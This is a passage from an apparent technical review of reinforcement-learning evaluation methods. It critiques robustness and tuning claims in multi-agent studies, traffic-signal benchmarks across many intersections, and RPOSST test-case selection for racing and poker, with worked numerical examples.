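The link Li and colleagues found between normal scores and robustness weakens as perturbations grow. When the environment changed, normal scores correlated strongly with both robustness (above 0.88) and resilience (above 0.95).

For each perturbation, the researchers calculated how far it cut performance and how strongly normal and perturbed scores were correlated. The study's best-known correlations, 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, describe the relationship between these two quantities. They show how consistently the correlation between normal and perturbed scores weakens as the performance loss grows, not how well a normal score predicts a perturbed one.

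For action perturbations, the pattern was weak (0.37, not statistically significant), but it rose to 0.69 when the researchers removed MADDPG. They had a plausible reason, since MADDPG trains with noise on its actions and is unusually robust to this kind of perturbation. But removing an algorithm because it breaks a pattern introduces selection bias, so the 0.69 deserves less weight.

Failed training runs may also have strengthened the correlations. Some versions used a learning rate ten times higher or lower than the default, which can stop a team from learning. Such a team scores badly with and without a perturbation, so a high correlation across all versions does not show that the best of the competent teams is also the most robust.

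Normal scores can be very misleading when an attack is strong. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) later compared eight methods for training single simulated robots to withstand altered observations. On a walking task, the two methods with the highest normal scores, 6,403 and 6,129, had the lowest scores under the strongest attacks, 185 and 401. The method that did best under attack scored 4,644, compared with its normal score of 5,585.

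### Robustness to one perturbation and not another

Li and colleagues also tested whether a team that withstands one perturbation will withstand the rest. They correlated the scores for every pair of perturbations. Correlations were lower between types (observations, actions and environment) than within a type, and also lower between perturbations of one agent and perturbations of the whole team. They call these groups "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that the correlations between groups are lower.

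The evidence for type is stronger than for scope. The reported degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations in the test of type and 144 in the test of scope. Thirteen perturbations form only 78 pairs, and the twelve that have a scope form 66, so the researchers appear to have counted each pair twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the F statistics, which measure how clearly the groups differ. The results for type (reported as 9.53 for robustness and 14.51 for resilience) would still be significant, but those for scope (reported as 4.36 and 7.00) would probably not be.

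The algorithms' strengths also depended on the type of perturbation. MADDPG handled perturbed actions better, while MAPPO and HAPPO handled perturbed observations better, and none had a significant lead overall. An evaluator who tests only one type could therefore find MADDPG fragile or robust, depending on which type they chose.

### When settings matter more than the algorithm

To put tasks with different rewards on one scale, Li and colleagues compare a change of setting with what the default team had learned:

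$$\text{change} = \frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

If an untrained team scores 10, the default team 20 and the new version 30, the change is 100%. The measure becomes unstable when the default team has learned little. If the default team had scored 11, the change for the same new version would be 1,900%. This may partly explain why, on the most sensitive tasks, the effect of hyperparameters spanned 190% for normal performance but 1,123% for robustness.

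In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a hyperparameter had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. The researchers tried learning rates across a hundredfold range but only three algorithms, two of them closely related. A narrower range of settings or a more varied set of algorithms might have reversed the result on some tasks. The warning about tuning is still fair, because researchers do choose learning rates from ranges this wide.

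Some standard choices hurt performance on average. MAPPO's developers recommend parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network, but teams in this study usually did better without it. They also usually did better without generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a common way to estimate how much better an action was than expected. A higher learning rate for the critic network generally helped.

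These are averages, and the best choice varies widely between environments. In a side test with MAPPO, switching off parameter sharing cut the score on the StarCraft map `3m` from 18.6 to 11.6, but raised it from 19,273 to 28,280 on a simulated running robot whose joints act as separate agents. Switching off GAE on that robot lowered the score to 6,629, although it had helped on the 18 main tasks.

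### Did the researchers test the gains on the tasks they tuned on?

Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, which improved normal performance by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. They then applied the same settings to ERNIE, a training method that discourages agents from reacting sharply to small changes in their observations. This raised normal performance by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96% compared with ERNIE at its default settings.

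The researchers chose the settings for the three ordinary algorithms using the same tasks and scores they used to report the gains, so the first set of figures is probably too high. If two or three dozen settings were equally good, picking the one with the best score would overstate its performance by about two standard errors on average. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends running the chosen setting again on new seeds and reporting only those runs.

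Their "early stopping" has a similar problem. During training, they repeatedly measured each team's normal performance, robustness and resilience, kept the saved version with the highest total, and compared it with the final version. Since the final version was one of the candidates, the chosen version could not have a lower total, and a significant improvement was close to guaranteed.

The ERNIE figures are better evidence. ERNIE needed new training runs, so lucky runs among the ordinary algorithms could not raise its scores directly, and its gains are unlikely to be mostly luck. However, the tasks and perturbations were the same, so the result shows that good settings carry over between training methods on a known task, but not whether they would help on a new one.

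### What reporting the worst of 50 environments does

For the environment perturbation, Li and colleagues run each policy once in each of 50 random variants and report the lowest score. This penalizes policies whose scores vary by chance. Suppose a policy averages 100 in every variant, with a standard deviation of 10 between runs. Its lowest score in 50 runs will average about 78, even though no variant is harder than another. A policy with the same average but a standard deviation of 5 will get about 89. A setting that only makes results more consistent can therefore look like one that helps a team cope with change. New runs in the lowest-scoring variant would correct for this.

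Some of the variants may also be impossible to solve. In voltage control, the listed ranges are 0.65 to 1.25 for the lower voltage limit and 0.705 to 1.305 for the upper one. If the researchers drew the two independently, the lower limit would exceed the upper in about 41% of draws, and no policy can keep a voltage both above 1.1 and below 0.9. Among 50 draws, some would almost certainly be unsolvable, and the worst score would probably come from one of those.

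Other ranges change the reward for a collision or a rotation, so the return may fall even if the robots behave exactly as before. These problems affect only one of the 13 perturbations, but that perturbation showed the study's strongest link between normal performance and robustness.

### How tuning can pass for a robust method

Suppose a researcher develops a new training method and tunes it until it does well under a perturbation. The table shows invented scores for this method and for an ordinary algorithm with three different settings.

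| Policy | Normal score | Perturbed score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, default settings | 60 | 36 |
| Ordinary algorithm, tuned for normal score | 80 | 44 |
| Ordinary algorithm, tuned for perturbed score | 76 | 57 |
| New method, tuned for perturbed score | 78 | 62 |

The new method leads the default baseline by 26 points under the perturbation. If a reviewer objects that this baseline is weak, the researcher may tune it for normal score, as is usual. The lead then falls to 18 points, and the new method's normal score is two points below the baseline's, so the method appears to trade a little performance for a lot of robustness. Against the third baseline, the only one tuned the same way as the new method, the lead is 5 points. Tuning accounts for the other 21 points of the original lead.

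Real comparisons can go wrong in the same way. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a simple learner appeared far better than the well-known DQN algorithm at landing a simulated spacecraft, until the researchers retuned DQN for that task. Architecture matters too. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) found that a robust version of PPO was more robust than earlier papers had reported, probably because this version included a memory network.

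### Three rules for a fair comparison

The rule that takes the least work is to leave both methods at their default settings. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) tests a modification to several existing algorithms and keeps each algorithm's published settings with and without it. This stops researchers from adjusting the shared settings to favour their own method, though that method might do better with different ones. But defaults suit the tasks they were chosen for, as the opposite effects of parameter sharing on `3m` and the running robot show. New methods also tend to have extra settings with no established default. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) kept one set of values for ordinary PPO on most tasks but adjusted two additional settings of its own method to suit the environment.

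Evaluators can instead give every method the same budget for tuning on normal score. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) allowed each algorithm 250 trials and picked settings by average reward. The budget should count combinations of settings, since a method with more hyperparameters would otherwise get more attempts. However, normal score is a poor guide to performance under severe perturbations. Tuning on it can be especially unfair to baselines designed for robustness, because many of them have a weight that trades normal performance for robustness. The tuning will tend to push that weight towards zero, which disables the robustness feature being tested.

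If the claim is about robustness, the most direct rule is to tune every method on perturbed score, with the same amount of tuning for each, and to use separate perturbations for the final test. The main objection is the amount of computation this takes. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each method in each of three environments, which took about 33,000 processor-hours, excluding tuning. To save computation, they first selected agents by normal score and dropped those that did badly against 40 attackers. They then ran the full set against the rest and reported the best agent. They therefore used the final attacks both to help choose the agents and to score them. They also tuned unevenly, trying at least twice as many combinations of settings for one of the new methods as for the older method it extends.

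It is also hard to decide how different the tuning perturbations should be from the test perturbations. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against one strength of attack did not cope well with much weaker or stronger ones. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), robots did best when the perturbation in the last stage of training matched the one in the test. Choosing settings fits a method to the perturbations less strongly than training does, but the same problem can arise. Keeping the tuning and test perturbations separate achieves little if they are nearly identical, but if they are very different, the tuning may not help and the evaluator's choice of perturbation may favour one method. A reasonable compromise is to test on new draws of the types used for tuning,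 and then on one type that no method has been trained or tuned on.

Under any of these rules, readers need to know how much tuning each method received. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to state the budget and to tune baselines with at least as much care as their own method. The checklist in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) covers whether the budget was equal and which seeds the researchers used for tuning, and it recommends at least five tuning seeds. Requiring one setting across many environments would limit tuning further. An evaluator who cannot tune on perturbed scores can still run the baseline with a few different settings under the final perturbation. If the baseline's score varies across those settings by more than the new method's lead, the comparison has not shown that the method itself produced the lead.

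## Traffic signals: one intersection against 164

Equal tuning makes a comparison of training methods fairer, but the result can still depend on the test environment. Intersections differ in their lanes, turns and traffic, yet researchers often test traffic-signal controllers on only a few. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) extended a test from one German intersection to 164 in Salt Lake City. The four learned controllers had looked good at the German intersection, but across the 164 they all performed worse than two simple controllers that do no learning.

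### The RESCO benchmark and its controllers

The controllers came from RESCO, a benchmark built on the traffic simulator SUMO and introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021). Its main tasks use road layouts and traffic levels from two German cities, Cologne and Ingolstadt. For each city, the tasks cover a single intersection, a corridor of several intersections and a congested region. Every 10 seconds, the controller chooses a phase, which is a set of traffic movements that can safely have a green light together. The usual score is the average delay per vehicle.

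RESCO includes four learned methods. IDQN gives each intersection its own network, which estimates the value of each phase from the queues, waiting times and approaching vehicles in each lane. IPPO uses nearly the same network but trains it with PPO to output probabilities for the phases. MPLight shares one network among all intersections and rewards it for reducing "pressure", the difference between the queues entering an intersection and those on the roads beyond it. An extended version, MPLight*, also receives the same lane data as IDQN. FMA2C adds manager agents that set goals for groups of intersections.

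The benchmark also has controllers that do not learn. Fixed timing repeats the same cycle of phases whatever the traffic. Max pressure picks the phase with the highest total pressure. A northbound movement with 12 cars waiting and 2 queuing on the road ahead has a pressure of 10, so it would get the green light before an eastbound movement with 15 cars waiting and 9 ahead, which has a pressure of 6.

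Ault and Sharon's results show how misleading it can be to test on a single intersection. The table gives the average delay in seconds for the two single-intersection tasks.

| Controller | Ingolstadt | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 19.85 | 55.07 |
| IDQN | 21.48 | 26.05 |
| FMA2C | 25.36 | 30.12 |
| MPLight (MPLight* in Ingolstadt) | 28.31 | 28.74 |

IPPO comes first in Ingolstadt and last in Cologne. These figures come from each method's best training episode, which is a form of selection bias. In the Ingolstadt region, MPLight's delay was 78 seconds in its best episode but rose above 200 seconds when training later became unstable. Ault and Sharon note that IPPO was unstable too. Over the last 10 training episodes, IDQN beat every other learned method on all tasks except the Cologne region, so IPPO's lead at the Ingolstadt intersection depends on choosing the best episode.

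### Three ways to pick a single environment

Jayawardana and colleagues describe three common ways of choosing one environment to represent a whole family. Researchers may pick one more or less arbitrarily, such as a particular intersection. They may use a generic case with typical features, such as a standard model of cancer progression for planning chemotherapy. Or they may use a simplified case, such as a chemistry experiment in which the instruments make no errors.

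To test these habits, they made five variants of each of three simulated tasks: steering a quadcopter past obstacles, swinging a pendulum upright and making a three-part robot swim. Each task had a simplest variant and a generic one, whose settings were the average of the other four. After checking that every variant was solvable, they trained PPO and two other standard algorithms, TRPO and TD3, separately on each variant.

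If the test environment is chosen arbitrarily, the conclusion depends on luck. PPO got stuck on two of the five quadcopter courses, repeatedly crashing into the same obstacle, so an evaluator who picked one course at random would have had a 40% chance of seeing it fail. PPO also failed on one of the five swimmers.

Methods generally scored better on simplified variants, which can hide differences between methods. PPO and TRPO did equally well on the simplest quadcopter course, but on another course PPO scored about 0.75 higher, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal.

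The generic case is misleading for a different reason. Performance at the average setting need not equal average performance across settings. PPO learned to swing up four of the five pendulums but never the other one. A test on a pendulum of average mass and length could easily miss a failure on a heavy one. Jayawardana and colleagues suggest that designers may fit the reward to the environment they have chosen. For example, the standard pendulum reward penalizes large torques, and the penalty may be too strict for a heavier pendulum.

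### Scoring a whole family

Their alternative is to score each method on the whole environment family and weight each environment by its importance. If method $R$ scores $s_{R,i}$ on environment $i$, and the weights $p_i$ add up to 1, the overall score is

$$E_R = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \, s_{R,i}$$

where $M$ is the number of environments. For traffic signals, $p_i$ is how often a type of intersection occurs in Salt Lake City. The researchers described each intersection by its number of lanes, speed limit, lane length, traffic inflow, and numbers of left-turn and right-turn lanes. Their appendix mentions 345 intersections, while the paper reports results for 164 "unique" ones. The likely explanation is that many intersections had the same features, and the number of duplicates supplied the weights.

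The score for each intersection is the average delay, normalized so that an untuned fixed-time controller scores 1. IPPO scored 0.84 at the Ingolstadt intersection, which means less delay than the untuned controller, but about 1.7 over the Salt Lake City family, the worst of the six controllers tested. Max pressure and a fine-tuned fixed-time controller both did significantly better than IDQN, IPPO, MPLight and MPLight*.

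The move to 164 intersections may not explain the whole reversal, because the test also moved to a different city, and the Ingolstadt intersection was the one where IPPO had looked best in RESCO. At the Cologne intersection, IPPO was already last among the learned methods. Stronger evidence comes from within Salt Lake City, where the learned controllers' scores varied far more from one intersection to another than the simple controllers' scores did.

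Fixed timing may also have benefited from tuning. Jayawardana and colleagues fine-tuned its cycle, which takes little computation, but left hyperparameter tuning and multiple training seeds out of their study. Some of the learned controllers might have performed better with tuned hyperparameters. But max pressure also beat them, and the paper does not describe max pressure as tuned. In a footnote, the researchers warn readers not to treat the results as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals.

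### The same problem in standard control tasks

Jayawardana and colleagues found similar changes in ranking on three common benchmark tasks. They varied physical properties such as mass, length, gravity and friction, and gave every combination equal weight.

| Task | Variants | Ranking on the standard version | Ranking over the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 576 | All four methods tied with a perfect score | PPO, TRPO, DQN, ARS |
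| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 120 | SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC, TRPO, TD3, PPO |

The standard cartpole task has a ceiling effect, but across the family of variants, PPO solved 61% optimally and TRPO solved 56%. All four methods struggled on nearly 17% of the variants. Some of these may be unsolvable, since the family includes extreme combinations such as a heavy cart with a very weak push. Unsolvable variants lower every method's score without helping to rank the methods.

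Rankings over a family of environments also depend on the weight given to each variant, so there is no single correct ranking. When the researchers gave the cartpole variants five different sets of random weights, PPO came first under one set and last under another. They note that traffic engineers in New York and Salt Lake City might reasonably choose different weights. An evaluator should therefore base the weights on where the controller will operate, and fix them before seeing any results.

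Testing on several tasks does not remove the problem if each task has only one variant. In a further experiment, the researchers ranked four algorithms by their overall score on one variant each of pendulum, half-cheetah and mountain car, and repeated this for every possible combination of variants. Any of the four could come first, depending on the variants chosen. SAC did so in 43% of combinations, TRPO in 26%, PPO in 19% and TD3 in 12%.

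### Estimating the score from fewer intersections

Training every method on every intersection takes a lot of computation, so Jayawardana and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the full score from fewer training runs.

The simplest is random sampling with replacement. The evaluator draws $n$ intersections, with common types more likely to come up, and the same type can come up twice. The estimate is the plain average of their scores:

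$$\hat{E}_R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} s_{R,i_k}$$

It is right on average but varies a lot between samples.

Sampling without replacement avoids repeats. The evaluator then weights each score by the intersection's frequency, rescaled so that the weights in the sample $X$ add up to 1:

$$\hat{E}_R = \sum_{i \in X} \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in X} p_j} \, s_{R,i}$$

This estimate was unreliable for traffic signals. Tests varied the weights to make "failure" intersections, those with average waits above 20 seconds, rare or common. The estimate usually made methods look too good when failures were rare, and it made them look too bad when failures were common. The probable cause is that common intersections are both more likely to be sampled and given more weight, so their frequency counts twice. The estimate worked well when an intersection's frequency was unrelated to its difficulty.

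The third approach uses k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts items into $k$ groups with similar features. The evaluator trains and tests only on the real intersection nearest the centre of each cluster, and assigns that intersection the combined frequency of its cluster. Suppose a town has six types of intersection, and traffic inflow is the only feature. The scores below are invented, and the evaluator would not know them in advance.

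| Type | Vehicles per hour | Frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| B | 300 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| C | 400 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| D | 900 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| E | 1,000 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| F | 1,100 | 0.10 | 2.2 |

The true weighted score is 1.205. With $k = 2$, the clusters are A, B and C, centred on B, and D, E and F, centred on E. The first has a total frequency of 0.6 and the second 0.4, so the estimate is

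$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 1.6 = 1.18$$

Two training runs give nearly the same result as six. Testing on B alone would have given 0.9 and suggested that the method beats untuned timing.

Clustering works only if intersections with similar features are similarly difficult. Suppose F has very short lanes that fill up and block the road behind them, so its score is 5.0. The true average rises to 1.485, but the estimate stays at 1.18 because the clustering features did not include lane length and the evaluator never tested F.

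In the traffic study, clustering generally gave the best estimates, which became reasonably accurate once the budget reached about 82 intersections, half the family. That saves only half the work, and other families may need a different share. Random sampling with replacement may take less work when there are thousands of environments, because its error depends on the number of draws and the spread of scores, not on the size of the family. Jayawardana and colleagues also recommend it when the environments have many features, because k-means then works less well. Another approach chooses test cases by how a panel of existing policies performs on them, but it requires scores that clustering does not need.

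### Showing what the average hides

Even an accurate average doesn't show how scores vary across intersections. Suppose a controller beats untuned timing at 90% of intersections, scoring 0.84, but scores 9.44 at the other 10%, where traffic gets jammed. Its average is 1.7, the same as IPPO's. A controller that scores 1.7 everywhere has the same average but never beats untuned timing.

Jayawardana and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a performance profile, a curve that shows how performance is distributed over the family. A common version plots, for each threshold $\tau$, the weighted share of environments where the method scores worse than $\tau$. When lower scores are better, this is

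$$P_R(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \, \mathbf{1}[s_{R,i} > \tau]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 1$, the curve would show 10% for the first controller and 100% for the second. If one method's curve is below another's at every threshold, it is the better choice however much the evaluator cares about severe delays. If the curves cross, the choice depends on whether typical delays or rare jams matter more. The researchers drew their own example from 80 trained models per method, chosen by clustering.

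### Retraining is not the same as robustness

Jayawardana and colleagues trained a new policy with each method at every intersection. Their study therefore tests whether a training method works across a family of intersections, not whether a single trained policy is robust. IPPO's score of 1.7 shows that training often went badly in Salt Lake City, but not how a policy trained in Ingolstadt would have done there.

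An evaluator can still define a family, fix the weights and publish a performance profile for a frozen policy, meaning one that has stopped learning. This takes much less computation because each new intersection needs only test episodes. With a fast simulator, the evaluator may be able to test all 164 intersections instead of sampling them.

*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark from the same research group, tests frozen policies in this way. It models 16,334 intersections in 10 US cities. The task is to control some of the vehicles to lower traffic emissions, while the signals follow fixed plans. The researchers used four algorithms to train policies on many intersections at once. All four often did no better than simulated human drivers, even in the city used for training. Two also performed poorly when moved from Salt Lake City to Atlanta without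 retraining.

### What newer traffic-signal studies do

Many recent studies still use few environments. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that PPO beat fixed timing and a controller that responds to passing vehicles, but it tests only one intersection and lists this as a limitation. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) uses four RESCO networks and scores each run by its best training episode, as Ault and Sharon did.

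Other work has widened the range of traffic in the tests. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) tests frozen controllers on 11 traffic patterns used in training and one new pattern, though on only two road networks. According to Pi-Star-Lab's *Reinforcement Signal Control (RESCO) Benchmark* page, the current version of RESCO includes a year of recorded traffic from Salt Lake City.

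*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) compared RESCO's controllers on five networks, with and without incidents that block lanes. Learning helped on one network but not on another. The table shows average travel times in seconds.

| Controller | Cologne corridor: normal | Cologne corridor: incidents | Ingolstadt region: normal | Ingolstadt region: incidents |
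|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 76 | 117 | 295 | 309 |
| Max pressure | 129 | 190 | 551 | 551 |
| IDQN | 92 | 150 | 243 | 263 |
| FMA2C | 88 | 127 | 253 | 282 |

Fixed timing beat every learned controller in Cologne, while IDQN was the fastest in Ingolstadt. Max pressure, one of the two winners in Salt Lake City, did very badly in Ingolstadt. The learned controllers' figures come from their best stretch of training, which makes their loss in Cologne more convincing and IDQN's win in Ingolstadt less so. In Cologne, incidents lengthened trips by 53% under fixed timing and 44% under FMA2C, but trips were still shorter under fixed timing, so choosing by relative change alone would have favored the slower controller.

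Nguyen and colleagues also trained policies without incidents, froze them, and tested them with incidents, then did the reverse. Training with incidents did not make the policies better at handling them. The researchers left out IPPO because it had overfitted during training. This is unfortunate, since a test of generalization should show what happens to a method that overfits.

Simple controllers are useful baselines partly because they fail differently from learned ones. Fixed timing reads no observations, so sensor errors cannot affect it, as *Sim2Signal* (2026) points out. A learned controller that falls below fixed timing when its sensors become noisy is doing worse than a controller that uses no sensors. But the evaluator should state whether the fixed timing was tuned. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026), for example, describes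 its untuned version as a "reference floor" and not a serious competitor.

Max pressure needs tuning too. *LightSim* (Su and Deng, 2026) tested it in a simulator that included the time drivers take to start moving. The average delay was 40.7 seconds with a minimum green time of 5 seconds, because the lights changed too often, and 0.53 seconds with a minimum of 15 seconds. In a simpler version of the simulator, the paper reported zero average delay for PPO and 1.09 seconds for max pressure with the 5-second minimum. Max pressure with the 15-second minimum also had zero delay.

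Su and Deng then compared five simple controllers in six cities. Max pressure ranked first in four, but the full rankings had little in common. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, averaged only 0.12 across pairs of cities. To test whether a learned controller beats the simple alternatives, an evaluator should run several simple controllers in each city, because the strongest one in one city may be weak in another.

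## Racing, poker and Atari-style games: choosing a few test cases from many

Clustering worked for intersections because an evaluator can count lanes and vehicles before training anything. Opponents in a racing game have no such list of features, so the evaluator can instead run a group of existing policies on every test case and use their results to decide which cases to keep. RPOSST does this to find a few test cases that give nearly the same score as the full set, while Multi-Policy Test Case Selection looks for cases that many good policies fail. Test cases chosen for one purpose can be misleading when used for the other, and both algorithms can choose poor test cases if the existing policies are too alike.

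### Reproducing a full score with a few cases

Training often produces dozens of good policies, and developers have to pick one to release without testing each against every opponent. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, a method developed at Sony AI for this problem and short for "robust population optimization for a small set of test cases".

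RPOSST starts from a result matrix $A$. Each row is a test case, each column is a policy, and $A_{i,j}$ is the average result of policy $j$ on case $i$. The policies in the matrix are called tuning policies. The researchers check the finished test on separate holdout policies, which stand in for policies that developers will train later.

Suppose the full test gives case $i$ a weight of $\sigma_i$, and the small test gives it $\hat{\sigma}_i$, which is zero for most cases. The small test's error for policy $j$ is the difference between the two scores:

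$$\ell(\hat{\sigma}; \pi_j, \sigma) = \left| \sum_i \hat{\sigma}_i A_{i,j} - \sum_i \sigma_i A_{i,j} \right|$$

Here is a small invented matrix in which the full test weights all three cases equally.

| Test case | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Full score | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.467 |

If there is time for only one case, C is the best choice, with a largest error of 0.167, compared with 0.267 for B and 0.433 for A. But the best equally weighted pair is A and B, with a largest error of 0.083. Choosing greedily, by keeping C and adding whichever case helps most, gives A and C, with a largest error of 0.133.

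Case A is useless alone because every policy gets the same result on it. It helps in the pair because averaging B with a constant halves the spread of B's results from 0.6 to 0.3, matching the spread of the full scores. But a small error does not guarantee the right ranking. The policies average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 on the pair, so policy 1 appears to beat policy 2 even though their full scores are equal.

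Testing against only the strongest opponent can be the worst choice. A poster by Morrill and colleagues gives an example with five policies. The stronger policy always wins, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Testing against only the strongest policy gives an error of up to 1.4, because the second-best policy loses that match even though it beats the other three. Testing against only the middle policy gives an error of up to 0.6. Using the second- and fourth-ranked policies together reduces this to 0.2, and using three opponents with unequal weights reduces it to 0.07.

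### A game between a designer and an adversary

When evaluators build a test, they don't know which policies they will later use it on. They may also be unsure how to weight the cases. A racing game's designers might decide next year to penalize leaving the track more heavily, for example. RPOSST therefore takes a list of possible weightings, called target distributions, and treats the construction of the test as a repeated game:

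1. The designer chooses $m$ test cases and their weights.
2. The algorithm draws $N$ pairs at random, each made up of a tuning policy and a target distribution.
3. The adversary picks the $k$ pairs for which the designer's test has the largest errors.
4. The designer's loss is the average error on those $k$ pairs, and the designer adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The k-of-N rule controls how pessimistic the test design is. If $k = N$, the adversary has no choice and the designer minimizes the average error. If $k = 1$ and $N = 100$, the designer prepares for something close to the worst case. As $N$ grows with $k/N$ fixed, the rule approaches conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of cases. CVaR applies to the test's errors, so "robust" describes the test rather than the policies being evaluated.

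RPOSST adjusts the weights using regret matching+. For each case in the test, it keeps a running total of how much better the designer would have done by shifting weight to that case. It resets negative totals to zero and sets the next weights in proportion to the totals.

In the main version of RPOSST, the adversary sees the chosen cases before picking pairs. The algorithm tunes the weights separately for every possible set of $m$ cases and keeps the best set as the single test for all future policies. With 46 opponents, there are 1,035 possible sets of two and 15,180 sets of three, so this is practical only for small tests. RPOSST can also add cases in stages, but that risks losing accuracy, as happened with the greedy choice in the matrix above.

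### What the guarantee assumes about the panel

Morrill and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds of the CVaR version, the designer's loss is close to the lowest that any test with $m$ cases could achieve. The gap shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{m/T}$. The test can still be inaccurate. In the invented matrix, every single case has a largest error of at least 0.167, however long the algorithm runs.

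The guarantee also covers only the tuning policies, unless new policies resemble mixtures of them. Suppose that a new policy's result on every case is a weighted average of the tuning policies' results, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. If $e_j$ is the test's signed error for tuning policy $j$, the error for the new policy is

$$\left| \sum_j w_j e_j \right| \leq \max_j |e_j|$$

so it cannot exceed the largest error on the panel. A policy with an unfamiliar weakness has no such protection. Suppose a fourth policy scores 0.9 on A, 0.8 on B and only 0.1 on C, where the worst tuning policy scored 0.3. Its full score is 0.6, but the test made up of A and B gives it 0.85. The error of 0.25 is three times the largest error on the panel.

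The researchers therefore recommend a varied panel that includes both skilled and unskilled policies, trained by methods similar to those that will produce the later candidates.

### Gran Turismo 7: from 46 opponents to two

The most realistic test used one-on-one races in Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator. The panel had 43 learned policies and three of the game's built-in drivers, and all 46 also served as opponents. Every pair raced 20 times on one track, swapping starting sides halfway.

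Morrill and colleagues ran RPOSST 100 times. In each run they held out a random 20% of the policies, tuned a two-opponent test on the rest and measured its error on the held-out ones. One of the four target distributions weighted all opponents equally, and the other three gave progressively more weight to difficult ones. The adversary focused on the worst 1% of errors.

RPOSST chose opponents 16 and 41 in 90 of the 100 runs. The table shows how often some of the candidates beat each of these opponents, based on the win rates that Morrill and colleagues published.

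| Candidate | Wins against 16 | Wins against 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 95% | 100% |
| 43 | 95% | 90% |
| 34 | 100% | 25% |
| 45 | 85% | 0% |
| 8 | 45% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

Opponent 41 is useful because it wins about half of its races, which divides the field evenly. But candidates 3, 8 and 45 lost every race against it, so those results alone cannot distinguish them. Opponent 16 is weaker, and the candidates beat it about two-thirds of the time. Candidates 3, 8 and 45 won 0%, 45% and 85% of their races against it, so including it removes a floor effect among the weaker candidates. It also helps confirm which candidates are strongest, since the best ones almost always beat it.

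Candidates 1, 29 and 43 did best against the two opponents, as they did against the full set of 46. Third place was close, however. With the two opponents weighted equally, candidate 43 won 37 of its 40 races, and candidates 30 and 33 each won 36. A test this short is better for ruling out weak candidates than for choosing among the best ones.

Building the matrix took about 20,700 races. Testing a new candidate then takes 40 races instead of 920, so the method saves races overall after about 24 new candidates.

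### How RPOSST compared with simpler methods

The researchers compared RPOSST with five simpler ways of choosing the two opponents.

| Method | What it minimizes | Most frequent pair | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPOSST | Worst 1% of errors, with adjustable weights | 41 and 16 | 90 |
| Minimax uniform | Largest error, with equal weights | 41 and 16 | 40 |
| Iterative minimax | Largest error, adding one opponent at a time | 39 and 32 | 87 |
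| Minimax over policies | Largest error over policies only | 40 and 16 | 92 |
| Minimax over target distributions | Largest error over target distributions only | 43 and 6 | 4 |
| Miniaverage uniform | Average error, with equal weights | 37 and 12 | 5 |

On the four combinations of holdout policy and target distribution that were hardest to score, RPOSST had noticeably smaller errors than the other methods. On the other combinations, it did about as well as the best of them. When the researchers changed the scoring so that any race with a collision scored −1, all the methods had larger errors and the differences between them mostly disappeared.

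The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the simpler methods were about as consistent but chose different pairs. Each run also tuned on 37 of the same 46 policies, so any two runs shared about 30. The result shows that the choice is stable when a few policies are removed, but not that a different panel would lead to the same opponents.

### Poker: a larger gain from unequal weights

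For poker, Morrill and colleagues used results from the Annual Computer Poker Competition for 12 programs that played limit poker in 2012 and 15 that played no-limit poker in 2017. In limit poker, players can bet only fixed amounts. The competition replayed each deal with the seats swapped so that neither program benefited from better cards.

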